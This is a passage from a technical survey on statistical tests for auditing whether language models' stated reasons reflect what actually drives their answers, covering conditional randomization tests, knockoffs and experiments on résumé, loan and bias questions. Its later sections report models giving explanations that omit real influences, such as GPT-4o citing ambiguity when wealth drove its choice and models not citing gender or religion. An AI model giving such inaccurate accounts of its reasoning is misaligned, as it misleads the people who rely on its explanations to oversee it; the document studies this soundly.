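A conditional randomization test (CRT) avoids the problem of strange inputs, because the language model never reads the redrawn values. But implausible values still invalidate the test. The proof that a CRT is valid requires the real column to be indistinguishable from the redrawn ones when the null hypothesis is true, and columns of blanks or nonsense are easy to tell from the real one.

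### Why some knowledge of the distribution is necessary

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that, for continuous data, no test of conditional independence is useful without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose X, Y and Z have a joint density, and a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every such distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Then, whatever the sample size, its power is at most 5% against every such distribution in which X and Y are conditionally dependent, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

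The result still holds if all the variables are bounded, or if the test meets the 5% limit only as the sample grows, provided it does so uniformly over all the null distributions. X and Y can be discrete, but Z must be continuous.

*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) gives a construction that helps explain why. Suppose Z is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many narrow strips. In odd-numbered strips every applicant has a degree and the model answers yes, while in even-numbered strips no applicant has one and the model answers no. Z determines both the degree and the answer, so the two are independent given Z. In a second case, half of the applicants have a degree regardless of Z, and the model answers yes exactly when the applicant has one. If the strips are narrow enough, data from the two cases look the same, with answers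 that always match degrees and no visible pattern in Z. A test that detects the dependence in the second case will therefore falsely report dependence in the first.

Many practical tests have only a weaker guarantee, called pointwise level. For each null distribution, the false-alarm rate approaches 5% as the sample grows, but no single sample size is guaranteed to bring it close to 5% for all of them. The t-test for a mean of zero has only this guarantee, yet with enough data it detects any other mean. Earlier papers claimed that a test of conditional independence had the same properties, but their proofs contained errors.

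Sutherland proved that no such test exists for continuous data. For any test with a pointwise level of 5%, and any margin above 5%, there is a dependent distribution against which the test's long-run power stays within that margin. This holds even if the distributions have smooth densities.

Sutherland also showed that tests with pointwise level can do much more than the ones Shah and Peters ruled out. Let Δ measure the strength of the conditional dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let δ be a threshold that the auditor chooses. There is a test whose rejection rate approaches

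α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ).

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the power approaches 100% if Δ is at least 0.1, but only 24% if Δ is 0.02. The auditor can't fix the low power by gradually lowering the threshold to zero as the data accumulate, because for some null distribution the false-alarm rate would then come arbitrarily close to 100% at ever larger sample sizes.

### Strings that appear only once

Neither theorem applies directly to text, because strings are discrete. When Z is discrete, an auditor can group the data by the exact value of Z and test for ordinary independence within each group. Sutherland proves that such a test can keep false alarms below 5% at every sample size and detect any dependence given enough data.

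Grouping identical texts only works if the same strings recur many times, because a group with one résumé leaves nothing to compare. If there were a billion equally likely résumés, a sample of 400 would have about a 0.008% chance of containing two that match.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) shows that this limits every valid test. If Z is equally likely to take any of M values, and M grows much faster than the fourth power of the sample size n, the power of any valid test vanishes. For 400 résumés, n⁴ is about 26 billion. Just 35 yes-or-no choices of wording can produce 34 billion different résumés. The theorem concerns growth rates, so n⁴ is not an exact cut-off for a particular audit, but the number of possible résumés is far larger than n⁴.

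More encouragingly, *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017) presents a test whose required sample size grows more slowly than the number of possible values of Z. This could help with a template whose fields have a few hundred combinations, but not with free text.

Grouping similar résumés instead of identical ones creates repeats, but *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* warns that such grouping can cause false alarms. X and Y may be independent given the exact text but not given the group. In a group of nurses' résumés, for example, the more experienced nurses might be more likely both to have a degree and to get a yes, so the degree would seem to matter even if it had no effect on the model's answer.

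It is also hard to find résumés that are similar enough. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* notes that distances between points in high dimensions shrink very slowly as the sample grows, at best in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. If a vector of 1,000 numbers represents each résumé, increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 lowers this limit by only about 0.5%.

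The auditor therefore needs outside knowledge. Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z, then checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Their test requires the product of the two mean squared errors, measured against the best possible predictions, to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size.

The problem is also solvable if the auditor knows the distribution of X given Z, which they can arrange even when every résumé is unique. For example, they could take 400 real résumés and add a sentence about an employment gap to each with probability one half. That probability doesn't depend on the rest of the résumé, so a CRT on the added sentence is exactly valid.

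### How much an inaccurate sampler matters

For a passage that the auditor didn't add, they have to draw the fakes from an estimated distribution Q instead of the true one, Q*. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* limits the damage to a CRT:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + d_TV(Q*, Q).

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It compares distributions over the whole column of values, so small errors on each item add up.

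An inequality due to Pinsker puts this in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(Q*/Q) over real values. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the average divergence is D nats per item and there are n items, then

d_TV ≤ √(nD/2).

For D = 0.0001 nats and n = 200, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% could have an actual rate of up to 15%. A sampler has this tiny divergence if it draws "woman" 50% of the time when the true probability is 50.7%. The exact total variation distance in that case is about 8 percentage points, close to the limit of 10.

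| Divergence per item | Extra false alarms allowed, 200 items | Extra false alarms allowed, 20,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 nats | 1 point | 10 points |
| 0.0001 nats | 10 points | No useful limit |
| 0.01 nats | No useful limit | No useful limit |

Larger audits need more accurate samplers, because a big sample can reveal small differences between real and fake values. To keep the same limit with 100 times as many items, the auditor must reduce the divergence per item to a hundredth of its previous value.

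These limits describe the worst case. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* proves that a CRT with many fake columns reaches its limit when it uses the statistic best able to detect the sampler's mistakes. A simple statistic, such as a correlation, may be much less sensitive to them.

The auditor can improve the sampler with extra texts, without needing the model's answers to them. If the sampler has k parameters and the right general form, the auditor needs far more than n × k extra texts, where n is the number of audited texts. For 200 audited résumés and a linear sampler with 1,000 parameters, reducing the excess to about 10 points takes on the order of ten million extra texts. Zhong and colleagues note that their version of the guarantee does not cover a sampler fitted to the same data that the auditor tests.

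For knockoffs, Barber and colleagues measure the sampler's error on attribute j with a quantity K_j. It is the logarithm of how much more likely the observed real and knockoff columns are than the same columns swapped. With an exact sampler, the two arrangements are equally likely and K_j is zero. For any ε ≥ 0, the knockoff+ rule with target q satisfies

FDR ≤ q × e^ε + P(K_j > ε for at least one attribute without influence).

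Suppose an audit of 200 items includes 20 independent yes-or-no attributes without influence, each with the same small error as before, 50% instead of 50.7%. With a target of 10%, the best choice of ε limits the average share of false findings to about 27%. This is also a worst case, and the actual rate could be much lower. Barber and colleagues also show that an inaccurate knockoff for one attribute leaves some protection for the others. False findings among the attributes with a K_j of at most ε still make up no more than q × e^ε of the list on average.

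### Language models as samplers

Language models are the obvious candidates for generating replacement text. A masked language model learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so it gives a distribution for one word given the rest. Its predictions for different words may be incompatible, meaning no single distribution over whole texts could produce them all. The result from Barber and colleagues allows incompatible predictions, as long as the auditor can construct knockoffs that are exchangeable with the originals under each estimated distribution.

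A generative model predicts each word from the words before it. If it rewrites a sentence in the middle of a résumé without seeing what follows, the new sentence may contradict the rest. The auditor can show the model the whole résumé and ask for a replacement, but a sentence the model writes on request may differ from what an applicant would have written.

Comparing two models gives a lower limit on a sampler's divergence, which the auditor can't measure directly without knowing the true distribution. Suppose model B gives the real passages a log probability that is 0.01 nats higher per passage, on average, than model A does. Then A's divergence from the truth is at least 0.01 nats per passage, and the table's bound is useless even for 200 passages. If each passage has 20 words, that is a difference of 0.0005 nats per word. The general guarantee is therefore unlikely to help with free text.

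A holdout test, for example, could give a false alarm because its statistic is the error of a trained predictor. A predictor trained on résumés that people wrote may do worse on machine-written sentences only because they are unfamiliar. The real sentences would then seem to help predict the answers when they do not.

The conditional permutation test avoids machine-written text. It makes fake columns by swapping the real sentences between résumés, and uses the language model only to judge how plausible each swap is. If q(x | z) is the model's probability for sentence x in résumé z, the odds of swapping the sentences x₁ and x₂ of two résumés z₁ and z₂ are

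q(x₂ | z₁) q(x₁ | z₂) / (q(x₁ | z₁) q(x₂ | z₂)).

If the model overestimates a sentence's probability by the same factor in every résumé, the error cancels when the conditional permutation test compares the original arrangement of sentences with a swapped one. The test's worst-case excess false-alarm rate is no higher than the CRT's. However, if each sentence fits only its own résumé, hardly any swaps are plausible and the test has little power.

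If a model wrote a chain of thought, rerunning the model from a point in that chain with the same settings samples the next step from its true distribution given the preceding text. This method, called on-policy resampling, does not give the distribution of a step given the steps that came after it.

### Replacing the text with a vector

Another approach is to convert the texts to embeddings and run an existing test on those. Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is valid in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*. They found that a model's summary of a parliamentary speech reveals the speaker's party or gender beyond what the speech reveals. Their theorem also covers an audit of cited reasons.

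Let X be an embedding of the cited passage, Y the model's answer, Z the rest of the résumé and v(Z) an embedding of Z. The auditor wants to test whether X and Y are independent given Z, but can only test whether they are independent given v(Z). The first hypothesis implies the second if v(Z) is sufficient, which can mean that it keeps all the information in Z about the answer. In that case, when the original null hypothesis is true,

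P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z) = P(Y | v(Z)).

The first equality is the null hypothesis and the second is sufficiency. Together they mean that the passage adds no information about the answer once v(Z) is known, so a valid test on the embeddings is also valid for the texts. The test is also valid if v(Z) keeps all the information in Z about X, even if it loses some about the answer. The auditor should fit the embeddings on separate data so that the fitting itself doesn't create a dependence.

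If v(Z) drops information that matters, the test can produce false positives. Suppose the screening model decides on years of experience, and applicants with an employment gap tend to have fewer years. If v(Z) loses the number of years, the gap still helps predict the answer given v(Z). The test would suggest that the model uses the gap, when it only uses experience. Dropping information from the embedding of the cited passage is less harmful, because it mainly reduces power. It can even help with validity, since v(Z) then needs to keep less information about X.

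The converse does not necessarily hold. If v(Z) contained the answer itself, X and Y would be independent given v(Z) even if the model relied on the cited passage.

Simnacher and colleagues tested how much insufficient embeddings matter by taking real speeches and summaries and simulating the speaker's attribute from an embedding of the speech alone, so that the null hypothesis was true. In one set of simulations, they generated a yes-or-no attribute from an embedding called Qwen. When the test's embedding of the speech included Qwen, the false-alarm rate was at most 12% (with 50 simulations per setting), against a target of 5%. When they used three other embeddings instead, the rate was 6% with 1,000 speeches, 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000.

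The false-alarm rate rose because a fixed amount of missing information becomes easier to detect as the sample grows. The missing information does little harm only if it is small compared with 1/√n, where n is the sample size. With 10,000 speeches, adding a fourth embedding, trained to predict the attribute, reduced the rate from 86% to 38%. But when the researchers generated categorical attributes from a different embedding, called Jina, leaving Jina out made little difference, and no rate exceeded about 13%.

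An auditor can't tell from the embeddings alone which of these situations applies. Simnacher and colleagues suggest running the same kind of simulation on the texts in question before the real test. To audit cited reasons, the auditor would keep the real résumés, simulate answers that ignore the cited passage, and count how often the test wrongly rejects conditional independence. A rate well above 5% means the test is unreliable on those texts. A rate near 5% is reassuring only for answers that depend on the résumé in the ways the auditor simulated.

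## Trials on simulated data and on image and text classifiers

To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need cases where they already know which features matter. They usually create such cases by inventing the data, the model or both. Researchers tried the local tests and the betting tests on invented cases first, then on real photographs and film reviews, where nobody knows which features matter. The classifiers in these trials output only labels or numbers and never cite reasons, so the results concern how well the tests work, not whether models cite their reasons faithfully.

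### Simulated inputs with known influences

Burns and colleagues tried the IRT and the OSFT on two models. One was a formula that took 100 features in 50 pairs and added a term to its output for each pair in which both features had a magnitude of at least 3. The other was a small neural network trained to sum the magnitudes of 25 features.

Each feature had a 30% chance of taking an "interesting" value, centred on 4, and otherwise took a background value. The tests also used background values as replacements. These were centred on 0 when the features were independent, and on a weighted sum of the earlier features when they were correlated. For the network, every interesting value counted as a true influence. For the formula, an interesting value counted only if the other feature in its pair had a magnitude of at least 3.

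The table gives the false discovery rate (FDR) and power of the one-sided tests, with a target FDR of 20%.

| Features | Model | IRT: FDR | IRT: power | OSFT: FDR | OSFT: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Formula | 0.2% | 39.3% | 0.6% | 83.6% |
| Independent | Network | 13.9% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 96.2% |
| Correlated | Formula | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Correlated | Network | 12.9% | 71.6% | 14.2% | 61.1% |

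The FDR exceeded its target only once, at 21.2%. In the two-sided versions it never did.

Power varied much more. On the formula with independent features, the OSFT found nearly everything it could detect. About 16% of interesting values fall below 3, and replacing one of those almost never changes the output, so power could hardly exceed 84%. The IRT probably did worse because it used only 100 redraws, which made its smallest possible p-value 1/101. With that minimum, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure had to select either none of the 100 features or at least five, and a typical input had only about six that the test could detect.

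With correlated features, both tests almost always missed the influences in the formula, probably because the background values could drift far from zero. The real value and its replacement would then often both exceed the threshold, leaving the output unchanged. The IRT's FDR was zero in this case only because the test found nothing.

Burns and colleagues also compared their tests with six existing explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, which score features but don't set a cut-off that controls the error rate. They used the known answers to choose the best cut-off for each of these methods. The IRT and OSFT still had more power in most settings, and were close to the best of the other methods on the network with independent features.

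Teneggi and Sulam checked their betting tests on three normally distributed concepts and a known formula, with 100 repetitions of up to 1,000 observations each. The tests kept false alarms within the 5% target and detected stronger influences sooner. But the conditional test never detected an influence, however strong, when it used a linear kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two observations are, and the tests use one to compare real and redrawn data. A linear kernel cannot distinguish some distributions however much data there is. The same test worked with a more flexible kernel, the radial basis function (RBF).

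### Networks trained on simulated images

Researchers who write a formula know exactly which inputs it uses. If they instead train a network on simulated data, they know what determines the correct label but must assume that the network learned it.

Teneggi and colleagues generated images made of four patches, any of which could contain a small cross, and trained two networks to say whether an image contained at least one. They counted a patch as influential if it had a cross and the patches already revealed to the network did not. They varied the noise and the amount of training data, and estimated how often a patch's contribution to the Shapley value was large enough to guarantee a small expected p-value. When this procedure missed a cross, one cannot tell from this design whether the procedure lacked power or the network had not learned to recognise the cross.

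Teneggi and Sulam trained a network on 50,000 images of coloured digits to count the digits of each kind, and it was over 99% accurate on new images. They had made the number of red threes depend on the numbers of green fives and orange threes. Blue twos and purple sevens were irrelevant, and blue zeros affected the red threes only through the green fives.

The tests asked whether the network's count of red threes depended on its counts of the other digits. With the RBF kernel, the results matched the way the researchers had generated the images:

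- The test of plain independence kept false alarms within the target for blue twos and purple sevens.
- The conditional test did the same for blue zeros.
- The local test nearly always found the green fives important in images with at least one orange three. It kept to the target in images with none, where the green fives made no difference to the number of red threes.

The rankings needed more data. With 100 images, the conditional test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives.

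However, a network that counts correctly only needs to look at the red threes. Its count can still depend statistically on the green fives because the two are correlated in the images. Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that matter most to an output, highlighted only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam consider this misleading because it hides the dependence on green fives. For an audit of cited reasons, though, Grad-CAM may be more accurate. If the network cited the green fives as its reason, these tests would support the claim, even if editing the fives out of the image left the count unchanged.

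### When the distribution is only an estimate

In these simulations, the researchers drew replacements from the exact distributions they had specified. Such trials can reveal mistakes in a test's design and measure its power under the simulated conditions, but they cannot show that the test stays valid when an auditor has to estimate the distribution, as with free text.

Tansey and colleagues examined that problem in simulations of the holdout test, where they estimated the distribution. The 500 features were normally distributed and every pair had the same correlation, so the distribution was far simpler than any real text's. Even so, the false discovery rate exceeded the 10% target when they used a single estimate.

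They brought the rate closer to the target by deliberately erring toward larger p-values. They refitted the estimate to 100 resampled versions of the data, which gave a range of probabilities for each fake value. Fakes that did at least as well as the real data raise the p-value, so they got weights from the upper part of the range, while the other fakes got weights from the lower part. Using the middle 20% to 30% of the range was enough to bring the false discovery rate near 10%. Using the middle 90% reduced it to about 5%, but power was only 28%.

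An auditor could apply the same correction to résumés, but the simulation does not show that it would be enough there. The 100 estimates might all share the same error, for example if none of them captured how an employment gap relates to the rest of a career.

### Photographs, blood samples and film reviews

On real data, Burns and colleagues used only the OSFT, because the IRT would have required generating thousands of replacements for each feature. They first applied it to Inception v3, an image classifier from 2015, using software to fill in part of a photograph with plausible background. At a target FDR of 20%, the test selected 72 of the 222 patches that the researchers had drawn by hand on 50 photographs, and 50 of the 169 patches that an automatic procedure had chosen.

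The selected patches often contained the object that the classifier had named, but this is weak evidence that the test was right. In a photograph of two impalas, LIME selected only the one on the left and the OSFT only the one on the right. Both choices look sensible, but replacing the right-hand impala greatly reduced the classifier's probability for "impala", while replacing the left-hand one hardly changed it.

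Some selections were wrong because the software had filled in the patch badly. In one photograph, the classifier's probability for "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.052 when the software replaced the airship with realistic sky. When the software instead replaced a patch of empty sky with something unrealistic, the probability fell to 0.811, and the test selected that patch too. An auditor could catch this mistake by looking at the altered image.

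The results also depended on the patches' exact positions. Burns and colleagues moved the automatically chosen patches diagonally by one pixel in each of four directions and repeated the test. On average, 74.9% of the patches on either of two lists were on both. Two lists of 50 patches with that overlap would share about 43.

For text, the researchers used BERT, a language model from 2018. One copy classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.1% accuracy, and another supplied replacement words. At a target FDR of 15%, the OSFT selected about 4% of the 95,518 words and word fragments tested from 1,000 reviews. Many of those selected expressed strong feeling, such as "terrible" and "pleased". In a positive review that the classifier had labelled negative, the selected words included "disappointed" and "destroyed", but also "You" and "though". The last two may be false findings, but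 this can't be checked because the correct selections aren't known.

The OSFT's proven limit on the false discovery rate rises with the number of features in each input. The reviews averaged about 96 words, and at least one photograph had five or more hand-drawn patches, so unless the test statistics were independent, the limit was at least 100% in both trials and guaranteed nothing. The actual rates may have been much lower, as they were in the simulations, but the trials did not measure them.

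Teneggi and colleagues tried SHAP-XRT on microscope images of blood, using a network that detected a type of infected cell with over 99% accuracy. They divided each image into quarters. In an image with a single infected cell, the quarter containing it had a Shapley value of about 1 and p-values near zero, whichever other quarters the network was given.

Another image had infected cells in two quarters. Each of these quarters had a Shapley value of only about 0.5, because either was enough for a positive result. For one of them, the researchers reported that the tests rejected the null hypothesis only when the network could not see the other infected quarter, which was the case in half of the tests. A Shapley value of 0.5 guarantees only that the expected combined p-value is at most about 1, so it cannot justify rejecting the combined null hypothesis, even though that hypothesis was clearly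 false. A résumé that states the applicant's experience twice could cause the same problem.

In this trial, the researchers replaced parts of the image with the average of the training images instead of sampling from a conditional distribution. The trial therefore illustrates the theory but does not measure how often SHAP-XRT gives false alarms with realistic replacements.

### Concept rankings and human annotations

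Teneggi and Sulam also tested eight vision-language models, which represent images and text in a common form. Such a model classifies a photograph by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a [class name]". The researchers used annotated photographs to check whether their tests ranked sensible concepts highest.

The experiment used ten animal species and twenty attributes for each, ten that the annotations listed as common in the species and ten that they listed as absent. Each method ranked the attributes, and its score was the number of common ones in its top ten. A random ranking would score five on average. The test of plain independence averaged 6.5, the conditional test 5.7, and an older method, which approximates the classifier with a simpler one based on concepts, 5.3.

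The rankings also agreed moderately between models. On a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, average agreement was 0.50 for the plain independence test, 0.46 for the conditional test and 0.36 for the older method.

The local test did much better on photographs of birds. For each photograph, Teneggi and Sulam tested seven features that annotators had marked as present, such as an orange bill, and seven they had marked as absent. The F1 score, which is 1 when a test selects exactly the features that are present, averaged 0.93 when the test held one or two other features fixed and 0.88 when it held four.

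This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the seven present features were the most characteristic of the species and the test drew its comparison images from birds with matching annotations. A bird with a characteristic feature is more likely to belong to that species, so selecting birds with the feature would change the average output of any accurate classifier, even one that doesn't look at the feature. An absent feature can also matter, since a lack of stripes is evidence that an animal is not a zebra. The annotations describe what is in the picture, which may differ from what the classifier uses.

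On a third set of photographs, which had no concept annotations, Teneggi and Sulam had to estimate both the amount of each concept and the distribution of the replacements. Agreement between models on the local rankings fell to between 0.53 and 0.59, from at least 0.81 on the bird photographs. They attribute the drop to these estimates. Even high agreement would not show that the rankings are correct, because a flawed method could produce the same wrong ranking for all eight models.

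### Later work on newer models

No one is known to have repeated these trials on current language models. The proofs apply to a model of any size, but the measured power and the quality of the replacements may not carry over from a BERT classifier to a model that reads long documents and writes its own reasons.

Related work extends parts of the approach. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs to features inside Pythia-70M, a small language model. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) uses newer models, but on tables instead of text. In simulations with real text embeddings, *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) found that some existing tests rejected true null hypotheses in up to 81% of runs, against a target of 5%.

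*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) comes closer to an audit of current systems. It covers 11 language models and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 330 tests of whether targeted changes to a prompt alter the model's decision. It compares each targeted change with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. Those substitutions are not drawn from the distribution of the words given their context, so the comparison is not a conditional randomization test.

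## Experiments on the words and attributes a language model cites

No published study appears to run a full CRT or knockoff procedure on the reasons a language model gives for its own answers. Several experiments come close by changing something in a prompt, measuring how the answers shift, and comparing that shift with what the model's explanation mentions. Some use formal tests, while others only produce a score.

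### Inserting a word

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions. In one example, Llama 2 70B had to judge whether the horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the model's answer probabilities by 0.7 in total variation distance, and its explanation was that joyous horses are not scrawny.

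An older test by Atanasova and colleagues inserts a word into the question. An explanation fails if the word changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it. A model can pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues' correlational counterfactual test (CCT) closes this loophole by measuring the correlation, over many inserted words, between how much each word shifts the answer probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. A model that mentions words regardless of their effect scores about zero.

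When Llama 2 70B answered first and explained afterwards, it scored 0.41 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.08 on multiple-choice common-sense questions. The older test had ranked the multiple-choice explanations as more faithful. These explanations repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not the words affected the answer.

The CCT has a weakness of its own, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, found in a study of 75 models. The score depends on how many of the inserted words matter. If a word either changes the answer or doesn't, the correlation is

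φ = √k (T − F) / √[(kT + F)(k(1 − T) + 1 − F)],

where T is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, F is the share of other words that they mention, and k is the number of influential words divided by the number of others. Suppose a model mentions 60% of the influential words and 10% of the others. If half of the inserted words are influential, it scores 0.52. If only 1.4% are, as for one large model on one dataset, it scores 0.19.

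The researchers instead request explanations of several lengths and measure the area under the curve of T against F, which does not depend on k. Larger models in each family scored higher on this measure. But the questions were about common sense, where the reason that sounds right is usually also the real one. The trend may not hold for hiring decisions, where a model may have a bias that its explanations leave out.

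### Changing a concept

Matton and colleagues changed whole concepts instead of single words. In their nursing example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man with a 26-year-old woman and chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the two genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, in 70% of runs. The 26-year-old's share fell from 74% to 30%, far more than chance could explain.

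The explanations cited the candidates' traits or skills in about 84% of runs and age in about two thirds, but never gender, which is strong evidence of an omission. The example doesn't show whether the traits and ages affected the answers, because the researchers did not vary them.

In the main experiment they varied every concept in a question:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in the question and writes edited versions, each of which removes one concept or changes its value.
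2. The model under test answers the original and each edited version 50 times.
3. The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the edited and original versions, averaged over the edits.
4. GPT-4o reads the explanations and records how often they credit each concept with influencing the answer.
5. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and their citation rates.

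Fifty responses give a noisy estimate, so the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all the questions together. They assumed that concepts of the same type, such as those about identity, have effects of similar size across a dataset.

The experiments used 30 questions from the BBQ benchmark, which were designed to elicit social bias, and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average scores with 90% credible intervals.

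| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain. The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man was checking an oven and a low-income man was asking for help with measurements, and GPT-4o had to say who was incompetent. It nearly always declined to choose. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an estimated effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an estimated effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. So the mention of wealth had made it decline, probably because of its safety training, although it gave the question's ambiguity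 as the reason.

The wealth result is convincing, but the 0.03 is harder to interpret. A divergence can't be negative, so noise alone pushes estimates above zero. With three reasonably common answers and 50 responses to each version, a raw estimate would average about 0.04 for a concept with no effect. The Bayesian model reduces this noise, but the main results include no test of whether a particular concept's effect is real.

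### A p-value for a single change

Rauba and colleagues' permutation test is such a test for any single change to a prompt. For free-text answers, they measure how similar the original outputs are to one another and to the outputs from the changed prompt. The effect size ω is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between these two sets of similarities. To obtain a p-value, they reshuffle the outputs between the two prompts and recompute ω.

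One experiment put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. For GPT-4, four medical roles gave ω values between 0.20 and 0.25, none of them significant, while the role of a comedian gave 0.32, with a p-value below 0.001. Chance produces an ω of about 0.2 in a sample this small, so a value that looks like a moderate effect means little without its p-value.

The experiment covered eight roles and nine models. Of the 72 comparisons, 18 were significant at the 0.05 level, while chance alone would produce about four. These p-values are uncorrected. Rauba and colleagues recommend a Bonferroni correction for multiple changes. This would lower the cut-off here to about 0.0007, which at most two of the 18 could meet.

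An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), applied the method to harmless paraphrases. The shift was significant for 15% of paraphrases with GPT-4, 5% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with the least stable model. That version reshuffled the similarities instead of the outputs. Similarities that involve the same output are correlated, so they are not exchangeable and the p-values may be unreliable. The 2025 version corrected this.

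### Searching for uncited attributes

Among these experiments, only the one by Arcuschin and colleagues combines a formal test, a correction for testing many hypotheses and a check on what the model cited. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes concepts that might affect decisions. Its input excludes the decisions, which avoids the bias of using the same output to suggest and test a hypothesis. Another model then writes two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without.

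The researchers test the concepts in stages, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number each time. They apply a Bonferroni correction and, because they look at the data repeatedly, stop early only if the evidence is extreme. With 40 concepts, the significance cut-off would be about 0.000005 halfway through and 0.00125 at the end. They also drop concepts that have less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the model calls.

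The effects were small. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women for interviews by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points across four ways of signalling gender, such as pronouns or first names. In the loan task, the same model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

About a third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd because these biases passed a stricter test on the same data. One possible reason is that the intervals ignore the pairing of the two versions, which makes them wider than necessary.

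The procedure finds only omissions. It drops any concept that the model cites in more than 30% of cases, so it can't show whether the model's frequently cited reasons influence its answers.

### Comparing highlighted words with random ones

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran a randomization test on explanations that list important words taken from a model's attention weights or gradients, rather than on reasons the model states. An auditor could run the same test on the words that a stated explanation quotes.

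The test keeps the top 20% of the words and removes or replaces the rest. If s is the model's score for its original prediction, the share of the prediction that survives is

[s(kept words) − s(empty input)] / [s(full input) − s(empty input)].

In the paper's example, a film review scores 0.78, the highlighted words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score 0.72, and an empty input scores 0.50. The two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the review's score above the empty input. The researchers repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less than the highlighted words do. The researchers calculate the p-value with the same formula as in a CRT.

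The paper describes beating 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%, as strong faithfulness, but the p-value for that result is 5/51, or 0.098, which is not significant at 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is stricter still. With 500 examples, a target false discovery rate of 10% and a smallest possible p-value of 1/51, it must select either at least 99 examples or none.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their main finding is that the result depends on how they removed the words that were not selected. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the words selected using attention for Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% when the researchers deleted the other words, and 42.6% when they replaced them with text from other examples. Deletion leaves broken sentences and the replacement text can carry signals of its own, so neither figure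 is clearly the right one.

That 44-point gap was the largest. Across 21 comparisons on short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points, and for the model Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both methods gave a win rate of about 77%. On long film reviews, deletion usually gave the lower win rate.

With deletion, the highlighted words had a win rate below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful. But 16 of the 18 win rates were between 40% and 50%, so most of these explanations were only slightly worse than randomly chosen words.

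### Removing what the model did not cite

When a model's explanation omits an influence on its answer, researchers can prevent the influence instead of exposing the omission. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) ask a model for an answer and an explanation, then have a second model delete from the question every concept that the explanation did not cite as an influence. The first model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and that answer replaces the original.

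In one experiment, the questions included a passing remark favouring one of the options. The researchers chose questions on which the remark had changed the model's answer, 100 for Qwen3.5-9B and 86 for Gemma-4-12B. They scored faithfulness much as Matton and colleagues did, but they scored it across questions and measured effects by total variation distance.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
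|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Instruction to ignore the user's opinion | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Removal | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The explanations also became more useful for predicting the model's answers to related questions. Before, they had made another model's predictions worse.

Removal helped less on the BBQ questions, which contain more concepts and no planted remark. Gemma's score rose from 0.62 to 0.82, but the intervals overlapped, and Qwen3.5-9B's score hardly changed. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the number of influential but uncited concepts fell from 12 to 6. The number did not fall for Qwen3.5-9B, which cites different concepts each time it answers the same question. The second model therefore deleted different concepts on each run, and these deletions introduced about as many hidden influences as they removed.

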